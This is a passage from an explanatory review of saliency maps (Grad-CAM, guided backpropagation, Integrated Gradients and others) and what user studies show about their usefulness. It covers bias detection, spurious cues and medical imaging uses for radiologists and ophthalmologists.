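Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a study of 168 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly. They then predicted which of six other photographs the model would get right.

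| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs, per cent | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups. For single photographs, their lead over the guided backpropagation group could have been due to chance. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, and Grad-CAM did best on two. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

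The study had no group without maps, so it shows only that people did better with Grad-CAM than with the alternatives, not that Grad-CAM improved their understanding. Even with Grad-CAM, they may not have done well. ResNet-50 classifies about 76 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24 per cent of the time. Yet after two practice rounds, 96 per cent of participants had agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps.

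The way the maps were displayed may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues laid its heatmaps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one and guided backpropagation's over none, though the original photograph appeared above every map, which reduced the difference. Kares and colleagues suggest guided backpropagation for audits where faithfulness matters most, but note that other studies disagree. Guided backpropagation failed the randomization tests, which is a strong reason not to follow that suggestion despite its good deletion score.

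### Tasks about the model and tasks about the picture

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55.3 per cent reported that maps helped people, 29.8 per cent that they hindered them and 70.2 per cent that they had no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could report all three results under different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

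Müller found a clearer pattern after separating tasks about the model from tasks about the picture. When people judged a model, maps were most consistently useful for finding bugs and biases, and they often helped more when the model's answer was wrong. Maps rarely helped people classify the picture themselves, and when they did, the model's answer was usually right.

The familiarity of the images helps explain this. People who recognise the object in an everyday photograph don't need a map to name it, and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no benefit from maps on such photographs. But recognising the object lets people notice when a map marks something irrelevant. Müller reports that Yang and colleagues found maps particularly helpful when a model misclassified familiar images, but not when it correctly classified unfamiliar ones.

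People have less to check a map against when the picture is unfamiliar. In a harder task, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to distinguish similar categories in adversarial images, and maps made them less accurate. Müller suggests that people who didn't know the objects found the maps convincing and so accepted wrong answers.

Maps can still help people learn unfamiliar categories. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) used maps as feedback while teaching people to tell similar classes apart, and the learners did better in a later test. The leaves in the study by Colin and colleagues were also unfamiliar. In all three studies, people saw several examples with answers before the test, so they could work out what the marked regions had in common, which they couldn't do from a single map of one unknown leaf.

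Müller also lists ways in which maps mislead people. People tend to infer that a model is right when its map marks an informative region. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that maps made people agree more with predictions the model was unsure of and less with those it was confident in. In interviews by Balayn and colleagues (2022), some experienced developers found an apparent fault in a few maps and stopped looking for others. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

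### Cues that nobody suspects

The husky classifier's bias was relatively easy to find, because every picture has a background and anyone can recognise snow. The same was true of the doctor and nurse classifier, whose maps marked faces and hair. Other classifiers may rely on a cue that appears in only some pictures and that nobody has thought of, which makes the bias harder to find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to rely on spurious cues. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to new images and counted how many predictions changed to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85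 per cent changed, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

They then compared maps from four gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation:

- On pictures with a visible cue, such as the tag, the spurious model's maps could reveal it. They were less effective for the blurred background.
- On pictures without the cue, the maps of spurious and normal models did not differ enough to reveal the fault. A developer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag has no reason to look for pictures that contain one.
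- On pictures with the cue, the maps could also suggest that a normal model relied on it. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, one likely reason is the multiplication by brightness, which makes white letters on a dark X-ray stand out.

The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other types of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues.

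Without a warning, no type of explanation was effective for detecting the fault. When people were warned, only concept activation showed evidence of success, and only when the cue was visible. Concept activation tests whether a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's predictions. The study did not test people with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients maps, so the result may not apply to those maps.

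Müller nevertheless counts this study among those in which maps helped people detect bias, because participants who saw maps were less inclined to recommend the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues considered the maps of limited value because these participants did not reject the model outright. The slightly lower rating is a real effect, but it is too small to prevent a hospital from using a faulty model.

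*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help reveal cues that nobody suspects yet after all, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. An automated check could use a measurable difference between two sets of maps, but a person looking at one set might still not notice it. Once someone suspects a cue, adding it to pictures and counting how many of the model's answers change tests it more directly than any map.

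### Retinal photographs

Sayres and colleagues (2019) gave ophthalmologists a model's predictions and Integrated Gradients heatmaps while they graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the doctors were more accurate with this help than when they worked alone or saw only the predictions. The help slowed them down at first, but they became faster and more confident with practice. But it made them less accurate when they graded photographs of patients without the disease.

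Müller describes the same study less positively, writing that maps helped only when the model's prediction was correct and could lead experts to see disease in normal eyes. In both accounts, the harm fell on healthy patients, so an average over all patients would hide it.

The doctors had to work out what each bright spot meant medically. An ophthalmologist can look at the photograph and judge whether a marked dot is a tiny bleed, a blood vessel or dust on the lens. But expertise can also make a false alarm more convincing. Because the map is rescaled, even a healthy retina may appear to have a suspicious spot, and a doctor who expects a lesion there may mistake an ordinary detail for one.

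A saliency map can mark a lesion correctly without showing how the model arrived at a grade. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that researchers had not established whether such networks use the same criteria as human graders. For example, a doctor might assign a grade partly by counting bleeds. If a map highlights five bleeds, the network may be counting them too, or it may be responding to the total area of dark red.

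### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Models that read chest X-rays have often relied on signs of how a hospital treats its patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that used signs of portable X-ray machines, which are common at the bedside. Models for a collapsed lung used the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can score well in testing but miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

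A coarse map may not show that the model relies on the drain. If the drain lies next to the collapsed part of the lung, one Grad-CAM patch can cover both. A radiologist who expects the model to use the collapsed lung will see the patch in the right place and may conclude that the model does. A finer map could separate the drain from the lung, but someone would still have to check which of the two the model was using. Comparing the model's accuracy on patients with and without drains would test this without a map.

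Maps can also miss the lesions that experts identify. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the map's brightest point fell inside the lesion marked by experts in only 41 per cent of cases for Grad-CAM and 30 per cent for Grad-CAM++. A radiologist could not rely on the brightest point to find the lesion, whether the map was wrong or the model had used something else. In Müller's review, maps usually did not help medical experts classify images more accurately.

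### Sensor readings and tables

Müller's review excluded time series and tables, but it describes two broader reviews that included them, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) and Fok and Weld (2023). Each contained only two or three studies of image classification, so their findings come mainly from other tasks. Neither found that explanations helped people more than the model's answers alone, so they give no reason to expect attributions to work better outside images. Both reviews covered many kinds of explanation, however, and because neither compared familiar with unfamiliar inputs, they don't show how much the reader's knowledge matters.

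Each value in a table with named columns has a name, unlike the pixels in a photograph. If an attribution of 0.4 belongs to "blood pressure, 180", a doctor knows which measurement the model used and what its value was. A raw series of 1,000 vibration readings has neither names nor a recognisable shape. If a map marks readings 400 to 420, an engineer must find out what the machine was doing at that moment and what normal vibration looks like before using the map.

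The baseline also becomes harder to choose. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.1 for every degree of a machine's temperature, and the sensor reads 21 degrees. Integrated Gradients gives the reading an attribution of 2.1 with a baseline of 0, but 0.1 with a baseline of 20, the machine's normal temperature. The first map makes an ordinary temperature look important, and a reader who doesn't know what is normal can't notice this.

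Saliency maps can help people even when the input doesn't look like a natural scene. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players maps of chess positions. One type of map helped them choose better moves, while two others led them to choose worse ones. Players already know the layout of the board and what each piece does, so once they see which square matters, they can work out much of what the map doesn't show.

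### Sorting maps by the question they answer

People sometimes misread a map because it explains something other than what they want to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting maps by whether they explain one answer ("Why husky?") or compare two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class, such as huskies, or a group, such as dogs. It places Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients among the methods that explain one answer for a single class.

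People may have had trouble with the foxes partly because they had to predict which of two similar classes the network would choose, and a map for one class also marks features that both share. Suppose the ears add 3 to the "kit fox" score and 2.9 to the "red fox" score, while the tail adds 1 to "kit fox" and nothing to "red fox". A map for "kit fox" highlights the ears, but a map of the difference between the two scores gives the ears only 0.1 and highlights the tail. The second map would show a viewer where to look for the distinction, but not whether the tail's colour or its shape made the difference.

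Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures to match these questions. For a map of why a model preferred class B to class A, one measure blacks out the highest-ranked pixels in steps from 10 to 90 per cent and tracks the probability of A minus that of B. If B starts at 0.7 and A at 0.2, the difference is −0.5. If removing the marked pixels lowers B to 0.3 and raises A to 0.4, the difference rises to 0.1, which suggests that those pixels favoured B. This tests the comparison directly, but it measures only the model, and another user study would be needed to show whether people make fewer mistakes with such maps.

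### Advice for radiologists in 2026

In their August 2026 review for radiologists, Durak and colleagues also recommend choosing a method based on the question to be answered. They suggest Grad-CAM for checking where a model is focusing, concept-based methods for checking whether it uses medically meaningful features, and uncertainty estimates for judging how reliable a prediction is. Their advice is not an official guideline.

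They warn that a radiologist can't tell by looking whether a plausible map is faithful, so even a well-placed heatmap should prompt an independent check of the finding. They add that a heatmap's opacity and position on the screen can affect how a doctor responds, regardless of its accuracy.

To avoid confirmation bias when two saliency maps disagree, Durak and colleagues advise radiologists not to simply choose the map that fits the diagnosis. If one method marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image, they recommend consulting validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and reading the scan without deferring to either map. The edge of the image might contain a label that the model has learned to use, and discarding that map would remove the only visible sign of this.

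They also tell radiologists to check whether a map marks labels, artefacts or patient identifiers. A list like this alerts radiologists to some cues they might not otherwise suspect. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people need such a warning, but it may not be enough, since the people they warned still did not detect the fault reliably with SmoothGrad. Hospitals would also need evidence about the maps in the products they buy, and the literature offers little. Durak and colleagues cite a review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality.
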